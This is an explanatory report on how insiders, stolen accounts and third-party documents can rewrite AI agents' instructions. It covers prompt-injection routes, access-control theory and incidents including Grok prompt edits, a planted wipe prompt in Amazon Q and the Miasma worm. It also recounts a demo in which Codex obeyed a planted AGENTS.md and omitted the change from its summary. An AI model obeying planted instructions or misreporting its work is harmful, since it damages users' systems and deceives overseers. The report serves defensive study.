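# How Attackers Change an AI Agent's Instructions Through Insiders, Stolen Accounts and Third-Party Documents

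## Where an agent's instructions come from and who can change them

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools to run commands, edit files, query databases or send messages. The model chooses its next step based on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Some of that text is material to work on, such as a bug report, and some is directions for how to work. An agent's *effective instructions* are all the text it treats as directions in a session, whatever its source.

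The person typing a request usually writes only a small share of an agent's instructions. The rest comes from *instruction sources*, which are files, pages, database fields or services from which the agent loads text that it follows. *Write access* to a source is the ability to change it, directly or by controlling something it depends on. Anyone with write access can redirect the agent without changing the model or its tools. The problem grows with the number of sources. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, agents that draw on more tools and outside data expose far more to attack than any single user prompt would.

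### What loads before the user types

The AI company Anthropic has published unusually detailed documentation on this point for its coding agent, Claude Code. *Explore the context window* walks through one illustrative session and counts the text in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

| Text in the context | Tokens | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 | Anthropic |
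| Saved memory | 680 | The agent, in earlier sessions |
| Details of the machine and folder | 280 | The program |
| Names of connected tools | 120 | Whoever runs the tool servers |
| One-line descriptions of skills | 450 | The skills' authors |
| Personal instruction file | 320 | The user |
| Project instruction file | 1,800 | Anyone who can commit to the repository |
| The user's request | 45 | The user |

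So 7,850 tokens are loaded before the user's 45-token request arrives, and none of them appear in the user's terminal. The counts are Anthropic's examples and will differ between projects, but the proportion gives a fair idea of how little the user contributes.

A *system prompt* is the text that a developer or operator places before every conversation to set the agent's behaviour. Anthropic writes the one for Claude Code, and a company that builds its own agent writes its own. Text from other people can also end up in a system prompt. According to the developer blog post *Claude Code Prompt Anatomy* (carlpaton, 2026), each server connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside tools and data, can add a block of instructions to the system prompt.

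An *instruction file*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is a file that a coding agent automatically loads and follows. According to Anthropic's manual, when Claude Code launches, it combines the CLAUDE.md files from the folder where the user starts it and every folder above. By default, it reads AGENTS.md where it finds no project CLAUDE.md. These files can import others, which can import more, up to four steps deep. If a project file imports something from outside the working folder, Claude Code asks the user for approval. Anthropic says this is to protect users from files that other people commit to a shared project. Claude Code asks only once per project, so the text of an imported file can later change without a new approval.

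Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it builds a chain of instructions once per run, before doing any work. The user's global file comes first, followed by at most one file per folder from the project root down to the current folder, up to a default limit of 32 KiB. Files nearer the current folder override earlier ones because they come later in the combined text. Someone who can write to a single subfolder can therefore override the root's rules for any session started there. Codex can also edit its own future instructions. OpenAI's *Customization* suggests that reviewers who keep repeating a remark on proposed code changes ask Codex, in a comment, to add it to AGENTS.md.

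Saved memory works similarly, except that the agent writes it. In local sessions, Claude Code keeps notes by default and loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of their index at the start of each conversation. The notes stay until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. If a tampered page led the agent to save a bad note, the note could keep affecting later sessions even after someone corrected the page.

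### What arrives during the task

A *skill* is an installable folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. Users often get skills from a *registry*, a public catalogue from which they install or fetch skills, tools or documentation for agents. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, describe a skill as a pair (*m*, *e*), where *m* is the descriptive document with its name and tags, and *e* is the set of instructions and scripts that do the work. For a user's request *q* and a collection of available skills *K*, the agent's action *a* is

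*a* = *E*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *K*)).

Here *R* searches the collection *K* for skills that match the request, and *E*, the language model with its tools, reasons over the request and the retrieved text together. Anyone who alters a skill in *K* therefore changes an input to *E*, and Qu and colleagues point out that nothing checks the integrity of the content between the two. Claude Code loads less text than the formula implies. At startup it loads only the one-line description of each skill, and it loads the full text of a skill once that skill comes into use.

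Some instruction files load only when Claude opens a file in a subfolder that has its own CLAUDE.md, or a file that matches a pattern in the project's rules. In Anthropic's sample session, two rules loaded this way, and the terminal showed a one-line notice for each but not the rule's content.

An agent reads internal pages and public websites by calling a search or fetch tool, which returns the page as its result. Runbooks and vendor-maintained documents can reach an agent this way. A *runbook* is an internal document that sets out the steps of an operational task for staff or agents to follow. A *vendor-maintained document* is a page or file that an agent consults as guidance and that an outside company or project can edit. Neither is part of the standard startup text of Claude Code or Codex. The agent reads them because its task or another instruction directs it to.

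An edit to an instruction file may not affect a session already under way. According to Anthropic's support pages, Claude Code reads the main CLAUDE.md files at the start of a session and does not reread them on each turn. A change takes effect in the next session, or sooner if the user opens the file through the memory menu or the program condenses a long conversation. Changes to a web page have no such delay, because the agent gets whatever the page contains when it fetches it.

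### How much authority each text carries

An agent may not follow every instruction it loads. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md and saved memory as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not promise strict compliance. If two files conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Permission settings enforce limits by blocking particular actions, and hooks do so by running shell commands at fixed points, whatever the model decides. OpenAI gives Codex a clearer order of precedence among files, but that order still depends on where the text appears in the prompt.

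Developers also train their models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of message sources that determines whose instructions prevail in a conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has a similar order of "principals", the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, then operators (the businesses that build on the model and typically write the system prompt), then users. The order is not strict, since users keep some entitlements that no operator can remove. Documents, search results and tool results do not come from principals, so Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take them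 into account without directly carrying them out. These rules are targets for training. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its production models do not yet fully match the specification, partly because no training process can cover every situation.

A hierarchy of this kind ranks text by the position in which it arrives, regardless of who last edited it. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message directly after the system prompt, so a line that a colleague committed last night has the same rank as the user's own words. The same line on a wiki page would arrive as a tool result, which ranks lower. An intruder who rewrites a system prompt gains the operator's authority, and a model that respected the hierarchy perfectly would follow the intruder's instructions, up to the limits that its developer has set for all operators.

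### Three routes into one company's agent

Take a company whose operations agent restarts services and sets up new servers. It has four instruction sources.

| Instruction source | Who can change it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 3 employees | At the start of every session |
| Wiki runbook | 240 other employees | When a task calls for it |
| One skill, installed from a registry | The skill's publisher, through updates | Description at the start, full text on use |
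| A vendor's setup page | The vendor's editors, whom the company does not know | When the agent fetches it |

Attackers can reach these sources by three routes. The first is through an *insider*, someone who makes unauthorised use of the legitimate access their job gives them. For example, an engineer with a grievance could change one step in the runbook, and the wiki would log a routine edit because the engineer has permission to make changes. Each of the 243 employees in the table could do something similar, so the size of such groups matters when estimating the risk.

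In an *account takeover*, an attacker uses phishing, a stolen token or similar means to get into a legitimate person's or service's account. The attacker could target any of the same 243 people, or any automated service that can write to the wiki or the system prompt. The edit may look identical to the engineer's, but the history will show the name of an employee who didn't make it. Stronger login security would help against account takeover but not against the engineer, who already has a valid login.

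The third route is through outside parties, who can edit text that the company's agent follows but are beyond the company's access controls. They include the skill's publisher and the vendor's web team. A thief who steals the vendor's password is also an outside party to the company, which cannot revoke the vendor's accounts or even count them. Mitiga's *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* (2026), in which the security firm also launched its own scanner for such files, describes configurations that give an agent standing permission to fetch and run whatever is at an external address. Mitiga observes that a developer who uses such a configuration is trusting whoever operates the address. The content may be harmless today and become dangerous after a single compromise.

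The vendor's page can change after the company has reviewed it. The *check-to-use gap* is the time between the review of a text and the agent's use of it, during which the text can change. *Pinning* addresses this gap by fixing a dependency to the exact version that was reviewed, usually with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content that no longer matches if the content changes. For the runbook and the system prompt, which the company controls, a more natural safeguard is *two-person approval*, where no change takes effect until someone other than its author approves it.

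### Where the category begins and ends

An attacker who edits an instruction source doesn't alter the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) or the code that runs when the agent calls a tool. Checking that the company is running the right model and software would therefore not detect the change. Hooks count as code here, although Mitiga lists them among instruction files, because they run whether or not the model follows its instructions.

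Code that an agent's project depends on can also change the agent's instructions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a library that, like any dependency, could run code in the environment where Codex was working. The library wrote an AGENTS.md file there. When a developer asked Codex to change a greeting, Codex followed the instructions in that file, added a long delay to the program and left the delay out of its summary. The library's author didn't need an account on the repository, so the definition of write access has to include control over anything an instruction source depends on.

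OpenAI received the report in July 2025. In August it concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment in an article that also recommends the company's own scanning and filtering tools. OpenAI's reasoning is sound for an attacker who can already run code, but it does not apply to one who can only edit a wiki page, because that attack works only if the agent follows the instructions on the page.

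*Indirect prompt injection* is an attack in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads during a task. Usually that text, such as a customer's email or a web page to summarise, was not supplied as guidance for the agent. The agent has no reason to obey anything in it, and a model that always treated such text as information would be safe from its commands. A runbook, however, is meant to be followed, and an agent that refused to follow it would be useless to the operations team. The model then has to judge whether the company's people really wrote a particular step, and the text alone may not be enough to tell. Experimenters can measure either kind of attack by its *attack success rate*, the share of test runs in which the agent carried out the planted instruction.

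When a user tells an agent to follow a document, the line between instructions and information becomes less clear. A vendor's setup page is normally just a tool result, even if an employee asks the agent to set up a server by following it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should weigh the page in light of what its principals want, but here a principal wants the steps carried out. An unknown person who edited the page would therefore in effect have the employee's authority for any step that looks like part of the setup. The first edition of OpenAI's specification, from 2024, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes and discusses, classed text in attachments and tool outputs as untrusted by default but let explicit instructions lift that default.

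Such permission easily becomes permanent. Anthropic advises users who find themselves pasting the same playbook into the chat for the third time to save it as a skill. This is sensible and saves work, but a saved skill loads in whatever form its last editor left it, and the user no longer has to handle the text each time, as they did when pasting it.

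## What access-control theory predicts

Access control is the part of computer security that deals with who may read or change what. Three of its older results are about programs that act on text or names that someone else provides. Researchers developed them for shared mainframes and Unix machines, but they apply to AI agents with little adjustment.

### Taking direction from less trusted text

Early work on military computer security dealt mostly with secrecy. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, dealt with improper changes. One example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, so almost anyone should have read access. But logistics programs would depend on it in a national emergency, so almost nobody should be able to change it.

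Biba's model divides a system into subjects, which are running programs, and objects, such as files. Each has an integrity level, *il*, that people outside the system assign. An object's level reflects how much damage an improper change could do, and a subject's level reflects how far the organisation trusts its user. Under the strictest policy, a subject *s* and an object *o* must satisfy two rules:

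- *s* may read *o* only if *il*(*s*) ≤ *il*(*o*).
- *s* may change *o* only if *il*(*o*) ≤ *il*(*s*).

The first rule stops a trusted program from reading an untrusted file and then damaging an important file itself. The second stops an untrusted program from overwriting an important file directly. Biba treated running a program as a form of reading, since the machine gets its instructions by reading the file that holds them. The first rule therefore also limits whose instructions a program may follow.

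Under these rules, untrusted text cannot reach a trusted file, however many programs handle it. Suppose program *s*₁ reads object *o*₁ and writes *o*₂, program *s*₂ reads *o*₂ and writes *o*₃, and so on. At each step the rules require *il*(*o*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ *il*(*s*ᵢ) ≤ *il*(*o*ᵢ), so the last object in the chain can never have a higher level than the first.

The company's operations agent can restart services and set up servers, so it needs a high integrity level. Suppose the agent and its system prompt are at level 3, the wiki is at level 2, and the skill and the vendor's page are at level 1. Of these four sources, strict integrity would let the agent read only its system prompt. This would protect the agent from the other three but make it of little use to the operations team.

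Biba acknowledged that his strictest policy made many objects unreadable and described two looser ones. The low-water mark policy lets a subject read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trusted object it has read. An agent that opened the vendor's setup page would drop to level 1 and lose the right to set up the server it was reading about. MITRE's report calls this "rather disagreeable behavior" because a program can lose access to its own work and regain it only by restarting.

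The ring policy keeps levels fixed and restricts only what a subject may change. The subject can read anything but has to check for itself that what it reads is sound, and Biba expected someone to verify that the program does this. Coding agents such as Claude Code work roughly this way, with permission settings that limit their actions and a model that checks the text they read. But nobody knows how to verify a language model the way Biba had in mind.

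### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to the system folder it was stored in, so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

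The user had no right to touch that file, and the compiler did what it was written to do. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its folder permission, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular write. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later connected this problem to Biba's in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, which formally defines a program free of such attacks and relates that definition to the integrity of information flows.

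An agent has the same two kinds of authority. For example, a developer at the company might be allowed to edit the runbook but not to create administrator accounts on servers. If the agent follows the runbook and can create those accounts, the developer can use the agent's authority by adding one line. Hardy's user could only supply a file name, but someone who edits a runbook can call for any action that the agent's tools allow.

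Tymshare first tried a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had no capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one. The equivalent for the operations agent is a credential that works only on the server the task concerns. This limits the damage to that server, but the agent could still carry out a tampered step there because the task requires authority over it.

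### Checking a text and using it later

Bishop and Dilger's *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* studies a flaw that arises when a program checks something about an object and then acts as if the result still holds. In their basic example, a Unix program with full administrator rights has to save data to a user's file. It checks that the user may write to the file with a given name, then opens the file with that name. Between the two steps, an attacker makes the name refer to the system's password file, so the program opens that file without checking whether the user may write to it.

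The attack works only if there is an interval between check and use and the attacker can change something during it. Bishop and Dilger traced this interval to the way Unix programs refer to files. The system looks up a path name again each time a program uses it, so the same name can later refer to a different file. A file descriptor, the reference a program gets when it opens a file, stays attached to the same file.

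Web addresses and skill names behave like path names, because the agent gets whatever they refer to when it fetches them. The survey *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) describes this as a shift in what attackers can reach, and contrasts the fixed parts of ordinary software with the dependencies an agent picks up while running. The gap between check and use is also far longer for an agent. A Unix attacker has to win a race against a running program, but if a company approves a vendor's page in January and the agent fetches it in June, an attacker has five months to change the page.

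Pinning a file by hash gives more protection than using a file descriptor. A descriptor keeps referring to the same file, but someone can still change the file's contents, and Bishop and Dilger point out that this is enough for an attack when the program is reading the file. A hash fixes the contents, but it covers only the text it was computed from. If a pinned skill tells the agent to follow a web page, someone can still change that page.

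Bishop and Dilger also proved a small result about path names. Let *w* be true of a name if an untrusted user can change what it refers to during the interval. For a file *f* inside folders *d*₁ to *d*ₙ,

*w*(*d*₁/*d*₂/…/*d*ₙ/*f*) = *w*(*d*₁) or *w*(*d*₂) or … or *w*(*d*ₙ) or *w*(*f*).

Anyone who can swap a folder can swap everything under it, so one weak component makes the whole path untrustworthy.

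### Everyone who can instruct the agent

An agent's instructions also depend on a chain of documents and accounts that different people control. *Transitive write access* is the ability to change an agent's effective instructions through any such chain. Anyone who can edit an instruction source has it, and so does anyone who can edit a page or file that the source imports or tells the agent to follow. Administrators who can grant these editing rights or reset any of these people's accounts also have it. To list everyone with this access, a company would have to keep applying these rules until no new names appeared.

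Biba's report contains an early version of the administrator rule. In Multics, the operating system he was writing for, each file had a list of the people allowed to use it, and anyone who could modify the folder above could change that list. Folders had such lists too, so a file's possible editors included everyone who could modify any folder above it. In a footnote, Biba suggested a function that would list all the users who might gain access to a given object. He thought that access lists gave only limited protection where users came and went quickly and shared a lot of data, as they do on many company wikis.

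In the running example, 3 employees can edit the system prompt and 240 others can edit the wiki. Suppose 5 help-desk employees outside both groups can reset any employee's password, and the runbook sends the agent to a cloud provider's instructions. The list of people who can change the agent's instructions now has 248 employees, plus the skill's publisher, the vendor's editors, the cloud provider's editors and whoever administers accounts at each of those organisations.

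### The chance that an attacker takes over an editor's account

Assume that each employee's account has a 0.5% chance of takeover in a year and that takeovers are independent. The 0.5% is an illustration and does not come from any measurement. With *n* accounts and a yearly chance *p* for each, the chance that attackers take over at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a second person must approve each edit, an attacker needs two accounts, one to make the edit and another to approve it. For three editors, the chance that attackers take over at least two of their accounts in the same year is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

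| Accounts the attacker needs | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | 1.5% |
| Any 1 of 243 | 70% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.0075% |
| Any 2 of 243 | 34% |

Two-person approval makes an attack about 200 times less likely in the group of three, but only about half as likely in the group of 243 if any member can approve any other's edit. If all 243 could propose edits but only the original three could approve them, the chance of an attack would be about 1%. The number of people who can approve edits matters much more than the number who can propose them.

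These figures depend heavily on the assumption that account takeovers are independent. A phishing campaign usually reaches many employees at once, and an intruder with one account can use it to write convincing messages to colleagues. If takeovers are independent, attackers have a 0.0025% chance of taking over both accounts in a particular pair. If taking over the first raised the chance for the second to 20%, the chance of taking over both would be 0.1%, or 40 times as high.

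Administrators have an even larger effect. Suppose that one administrator can reset the passwords of all three system prompt editors, and that the administrator's account has the same 0.5% chance of being taken over as everyone else's. An attacker with that account can log in as one editor to write an edit and as another to approve it. Under the same approval rule, the chance of defeating two-person approval rises from 0.0075% to about 0.51%, nearly 70 times higher.

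Shared causes lower the 70% figure. The expected number of takeovers among 243 accounts is about 1.2 a year whether or not the takeovers are independent, but if they come in clusters, more years pass without any. If accounts were always taken over together in groups of ten, the chance of at least one takeover in a given year would be about 11%. So for the same rate per account, assuming independence tends to overstate the risk when an attacker needs only one account and understate it when the attacker needs two.

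### Why an instruction hierarchy cannot identify the author

Biba's guarantee holds only if people have assigned the levels correctly and authorised subjects make changes through programs that are not malicious. An instruction hierarchy has a similar weakness because it ranks text by the channel it arrives through.

Suppose an engineer adds a step to the runbook telling the agent to install a monitoring program from a certain address. Now suppose an intruder who has her password and controls that address adds the same step. In both cases the model receives the same words through the same channel at the same rank. Its choice of action depends only on what it receives, so it is equally likely to follow the step. More training on the hierarchy cannot help the model tell the two cases apart, because the inputs are identical.

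Many intruders would write something more suspicious, such as a step that sends passwords to an unfamiliar address. A model might well refuse that step, which is useful protection. But the model is judging what the step would do, and it may have little reason for suspicion when the edit resembles ordinary work. Genuine runbooks also contain alarming steps, such as deleting a database or switching off monitoring during maintenance, so a model that refused all such steps would often refuse the company's real instructions.

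Showing the model the name on each edit would not help, because an insider and an intruder with a stolen password both appear as authorised employees. A record that a second person approved the change would be more informative, but the approval process provides that evidence and the hierarchy adds nothing to it.

### How OWASP and MITRE classify the routes

Two widely used catalogues cover attacks of this kind. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications, has published one for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes ten categories and gives an incident for most of them. MITRE, the research organisation that published Biba's report, maintains the other catalogue, ATLAS. ATLAS groups techniques for attacking AI systems by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining initial access.

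OWASP's first category, Agent Goal Hijack, covers attackers who use text to redirect an agent. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives examples of where attackers can hide that text, including emails, PDFs and other agents' output. Memory & Context Poisoning covers false material in an agent's memory or document stores, and Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities covers tools, prompts and other components that the agent loads from outside. Confused deputies come under Identity & Privilege Abuse. In Sotiropoulos's example, a powerful access token for the code-hosting service GitHub leaks to a less privileged agent, and an attacker gets that agent to expose or delete a private repository.

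ATLAS classifies the same attacks by what the attacker does. MITRE D3FEND's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an ATLAS entry reproduced in MITRE's catalogue of defences, covers changes to system prompts and knowledge sources, and warns that these changes affect every agent sharing the configuration. D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers documents that an attacker places on the victim's system for an agent's tools to find. D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes an attack that uses the check-to-use gap. The attacker publishes a sound component, waits for people to adopt it, then releases a malicious update. The entry explains that users often examine a component most closely when deciding whether to adopt it.

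A vendor's web page is harder to classify because it is not on the victim's system. In its investigation of the open-source agent OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) listed instructions in web search results under "Drive-by Compromise", an older term for attacks through sites that the victim visits. It listed third-party skills under both drive-by compromise and supply-chain compromise.

The table matches four edits from the running example to the closest entries.

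| Edit | OWASP category | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder with an employee's account changes the system prompt | Agent Goal Hijack | Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| An insider changes the runbook | Agent Goal Hijack or Memory & Context Poisoning | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning or Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| The publisher turns an adopted skill malicious in an update | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull |
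| Someone at the vendor changes the setup page | Agent Goal Hijack or Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Drive-by Compromise |

If the insider had changed the system prompt and the intruder had changed the runbook, the labels in the first two rows would stay the same. Both catalogues separate outside components fairly well, but these entries do not distinguish a dishonest employee from an intruder using an employee's stolen password. OWASP's definition of Rogue Agents mentions "insider threats", but the term there refers to the agents themselves. A company that recorded incidents only by these labels could not tell from its records whether stronger login security would have prevented them.

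The catalogues also don't show how common each attack is. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades of evidence: "feasible" for techniques shown to work in research, "demonstrated" for those that worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" for those that attackers have used in real incidents, whether once or every day.

The older theory has the same limitation. It identifies who could redirect an agent, but someone has to supply the rate used in the takeover calculation. The theory also gives little indication of how often an agent would comply. Hardy's compiler wrote to whatever file the user named, whereas a language model may follow a planted instruction in one run and ignore it in the next. A rough estimate of the yearly risk is the chance of a takeover, multiplied by the chance that the intruder edits an instruction source and the chance that the agent follows the edit.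 With the 70% figure for a takeover, a 2% chance of an edit and a 50% chance of compliance, the result is 0.7%. All three inputs are assumptions, and a company would need incident data and experiments to replace them.

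## Reported cases of insiders and stolen accounts

Published incidents are the most direct evidence that people redirect AI systems by editing their instructions. In the two clearest cases, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, followed a change to its system prompt that xAI later disowned. There are more reports of stolen access, but most of those attackers planted ordinary code, sometimes along with written instructions for an agent.

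### Two unapproved edits to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, users of X reported that Grok's instructions for handling search results contained a new line telling the chatbot to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of Musk's company xAI, confirmed the edit. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee had come from OpenAI and, according to Babuschkin, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

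According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the edit would help, and that code reviewers had missed it. So xAI apparently had a review step. The employee counts as an insider because they made the edit without approval, but if Babuschkin was right, they meant no harm, and a reviewer looking only for sabotage could easily have let the edit through.

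Futurism quoted Babuschkin as saying that xAI reverted the prompt "immediately" once people pointed it out, and The Decoder (2025) had reported his confirmation by 23 February. In the quoted remarks, he does not say when the prompt was edited, so it is unclear how long Grok used the edited version. He also does not promise a new control. He defended the company's openness, arguing that xAI leaves its system prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks Grok to do.

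The second edit had more visible effects. On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X, which replies to users' posts, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. In an explanation published on Thursday night and quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quoted xAI's admission that someone had "circumvented" its existing code review process for prompt changes.

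Grok seemed to be behaving normally by the next day. The edit lasted at most about 42 hours, because xAI had reversed it by the time Bloomberg Law reported the statement.

xAI did not name the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI's promise to stop its own employees from changing the prompt without review suggests an insider, and some of the coverage took it that way. But an intruder with an employee's password could also have made an unauthorised change and got around the review process, and the published statement does not rule that out.

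The Decoder reported that xAI promised in May to publish all its system prompts on GitHub, tighten its review process so that no individual employee could make an unauthorised change, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. IT-Online quoted xAI as saying that the public would be able to give feedback on every prompt change.

Those reports date from the days around the announcement, so they cannot show whether xAI kept its word. Publication is the easiest promise for outsiders to check, although a published prompt helps only if it matches the one Grok is running. The review process and the monitoring team are internal, so confirming them would take an outside audit or a detailed disclosure by xAI. DiResta, a researcher who studies online manipulation, wrote at the time that publication could be a positive step or "transparency theater". She wanted companies to disclose when they had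 manually adjusted a model's behaviour in response to events, and to keep audit trails of its outputs.

The February case gives some support to publishing prompts, because users found that edit by reading the prompt. In May, users noticed the change because the replies were so out of place. If the May instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have seen its effects, and those who did might have mistaken them for the model's ordinary errors.

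Almost everything known about the origin of these edits comes from xAI. Outsiders could see the February text and the May replies, but only the company could know who made the changes, why, and how they got past review, and it had an interest in blaming an individual rather than its management. The effect on Grok is better established, since Babuschkin confirmed it in February and thousands of people could read the replies in May. Both times, Grok followed a system prompt that xAI says it never approved. But Grok was answering questions, not running commands, so neither case shows whether an agent would carry out a destructive step.

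### Amazon Q Developer

In July 2025 an attacker got a destructive prompt into an official release of the Amazon Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a widely used code editor. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the configuration of the extension's automated build service contained a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. An attacker used this token to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. AWS does not explain how the attacker obtained the token. Because the token belonged to a build service, stronger login checks for employees would not have limited what it could do.

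AWS refers to the addition only as "malicious code". Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* reports that the code contained a prompt telling the agent to return the computer to a near-factory state and to delete files and cloud resources. This fits the first version of the bulletin, in which AWS wrote that the change targeted command execution in Q Developer's command-line program. The attacker apparently altered code to give an agent new instructions.

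An attacker who can run code on a programmer's machine could delete the files without the agent. OpenAI made a similar point about the tampered library in NVIDIA's demonstration. An attacker might still use the agent because a few sentences can replace a program, the agent can work out the right commands for each machine, and a scanner built to recognise malicious code may miss instructions written in plain English.

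AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error had prevented it from running, so it did not change any customer's systems. The agent therefore never received the prompt, and nobody learned whether it would have followed it.

According to Daily Security Review, the malicious commit entered the repository on 13 July, AWS released it on 17 July, and security researchers raised the alarm on 23 July. By then, the prompt had been in a public repository for ten days and in the released extension for six.

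AWS's description of the incident changed over two days. On 23 July it wrote that someone had "attempted" a potentially unapproved modification and that no end users were affected. On 25 July it said it had distributed the code to users, and it told them to stop using version 1.84.0. AWS said both times that no customers were harmed, but someone who read only the first statement might not have realised that AWS had shipped the code.

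BeyondMachines reports that the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". BeyondMachines blames the break-in on lax handling of pull requests, which are proposed changes that a repository's owners can accept or reject, while AWS blames the token. Both explanations could describe parts of the same break-in, but AWS's deserves more weight because it is more specific and AWS has access to the logs.

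### Miasma

Miasma was a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. Tenable, a security vendor, traced the attack to one developer's stolen credential. The credential had been in the logs of infostealers, programs that collect saved passwords and tokens from infected computers, for seven weeks. Noticing and revoking it in that time could have prevented the attack.

In three waves between 1 and 5 June 2026, the campaign compromised at least 89 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. It affected Red Hat, Vapi.ai and repositories for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Tenable found that the malicious packages carried valid provenance attestations at level 3 of the SLSA standard. These attestations are signed records of where and how a package was built. Even an accurate record gives no protection here, because it identifies the build system and not the person who decided what the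 code should do. An instruction hierarchy has the same problem when an intruder writes through an approved channel.

The third wave involved AI agents. According to Kurmi's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, a report for StepSecurity, which sells protection for automated build systems, the attack on Microsoft began with a contributor's compromised account. The attacker used the account to push a malicious commit to Azure/durabletask, one of Microsoft's repositories. The commit added configuration files that would run a credential-stealing program when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code. Forkast counted five such files and noted that the commit was falsely dated 2020. The dates in a repository's history are therefore not reliable evidence of when someone changed an instruction file.

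The CyberSec Guru's *Miasma Worm Weaponizes AI Coding Agents* lists files planted in the same campaign. They are either settings that run a script or a written rule for the model.

| Program | What the attacker planted | What has to happen for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A hook in a settings file | The developer starts a session |
| Gemini CLI | A hook in a settings file | The developer starts a session |
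| VS Code | An automatic task | The developer opens the folder |
| Cursor | A written rule for the agent | The agent reads the rule and follows it |

Only the Cursor rule changed an agent's effective instructions, since the hooks and the task are code. All the files led to the same malicious script, so an infection through a hook is not evidence that Cursor's model obeyed the rule. The attacker had write access to the whole repository and used an executable setting for three of the four programs. This suggests a preference for executable settings, which are more reliable than persuading a model.

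*Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) analyzes the worm's later version for Pillar Security, which sells security for AI systems. It describes how a single stolen GitHub token let the worm write these files into every repository the victim could push to. Several of the hooks then ran with the developer's full permissions and without requiring approval.

It is unclear how many Microsoft repositories were infected. Fogel writes that the campaign reached 73. Kurmi reports that GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations after the malicious commit to one of them. GitHub may have disabled some as a precaution, so the number infected may be lower.

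### Stolen tokens used to plant code

Attackers with write access to a repository often ignore the agents that work in it. In one campaign, which the security company AIR Security named TrojanPony, the attacker used a token stolen from a developer to alter 20 of that developer's repositories, one of which had 3,300 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. According to Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe*, the attacker added a Windows malware kit and a script that automatically sent the projects' secrets to a Telegram chat.

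Both additions were code that could run without an agent reading or following anything. ID.nl confirms that all 20 repositories belonged to one legitimate developer, so they are evidence of one stolen token, not 20 separate break-ins.

The rest of the campaign did target users of AI agents, but it didn't need a stolen account. AIR Security counted 487 public repositories containing the malware, and Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) reports that 413 of them were fake copies of tools or skills. Neither figure measures how many computers were infected.

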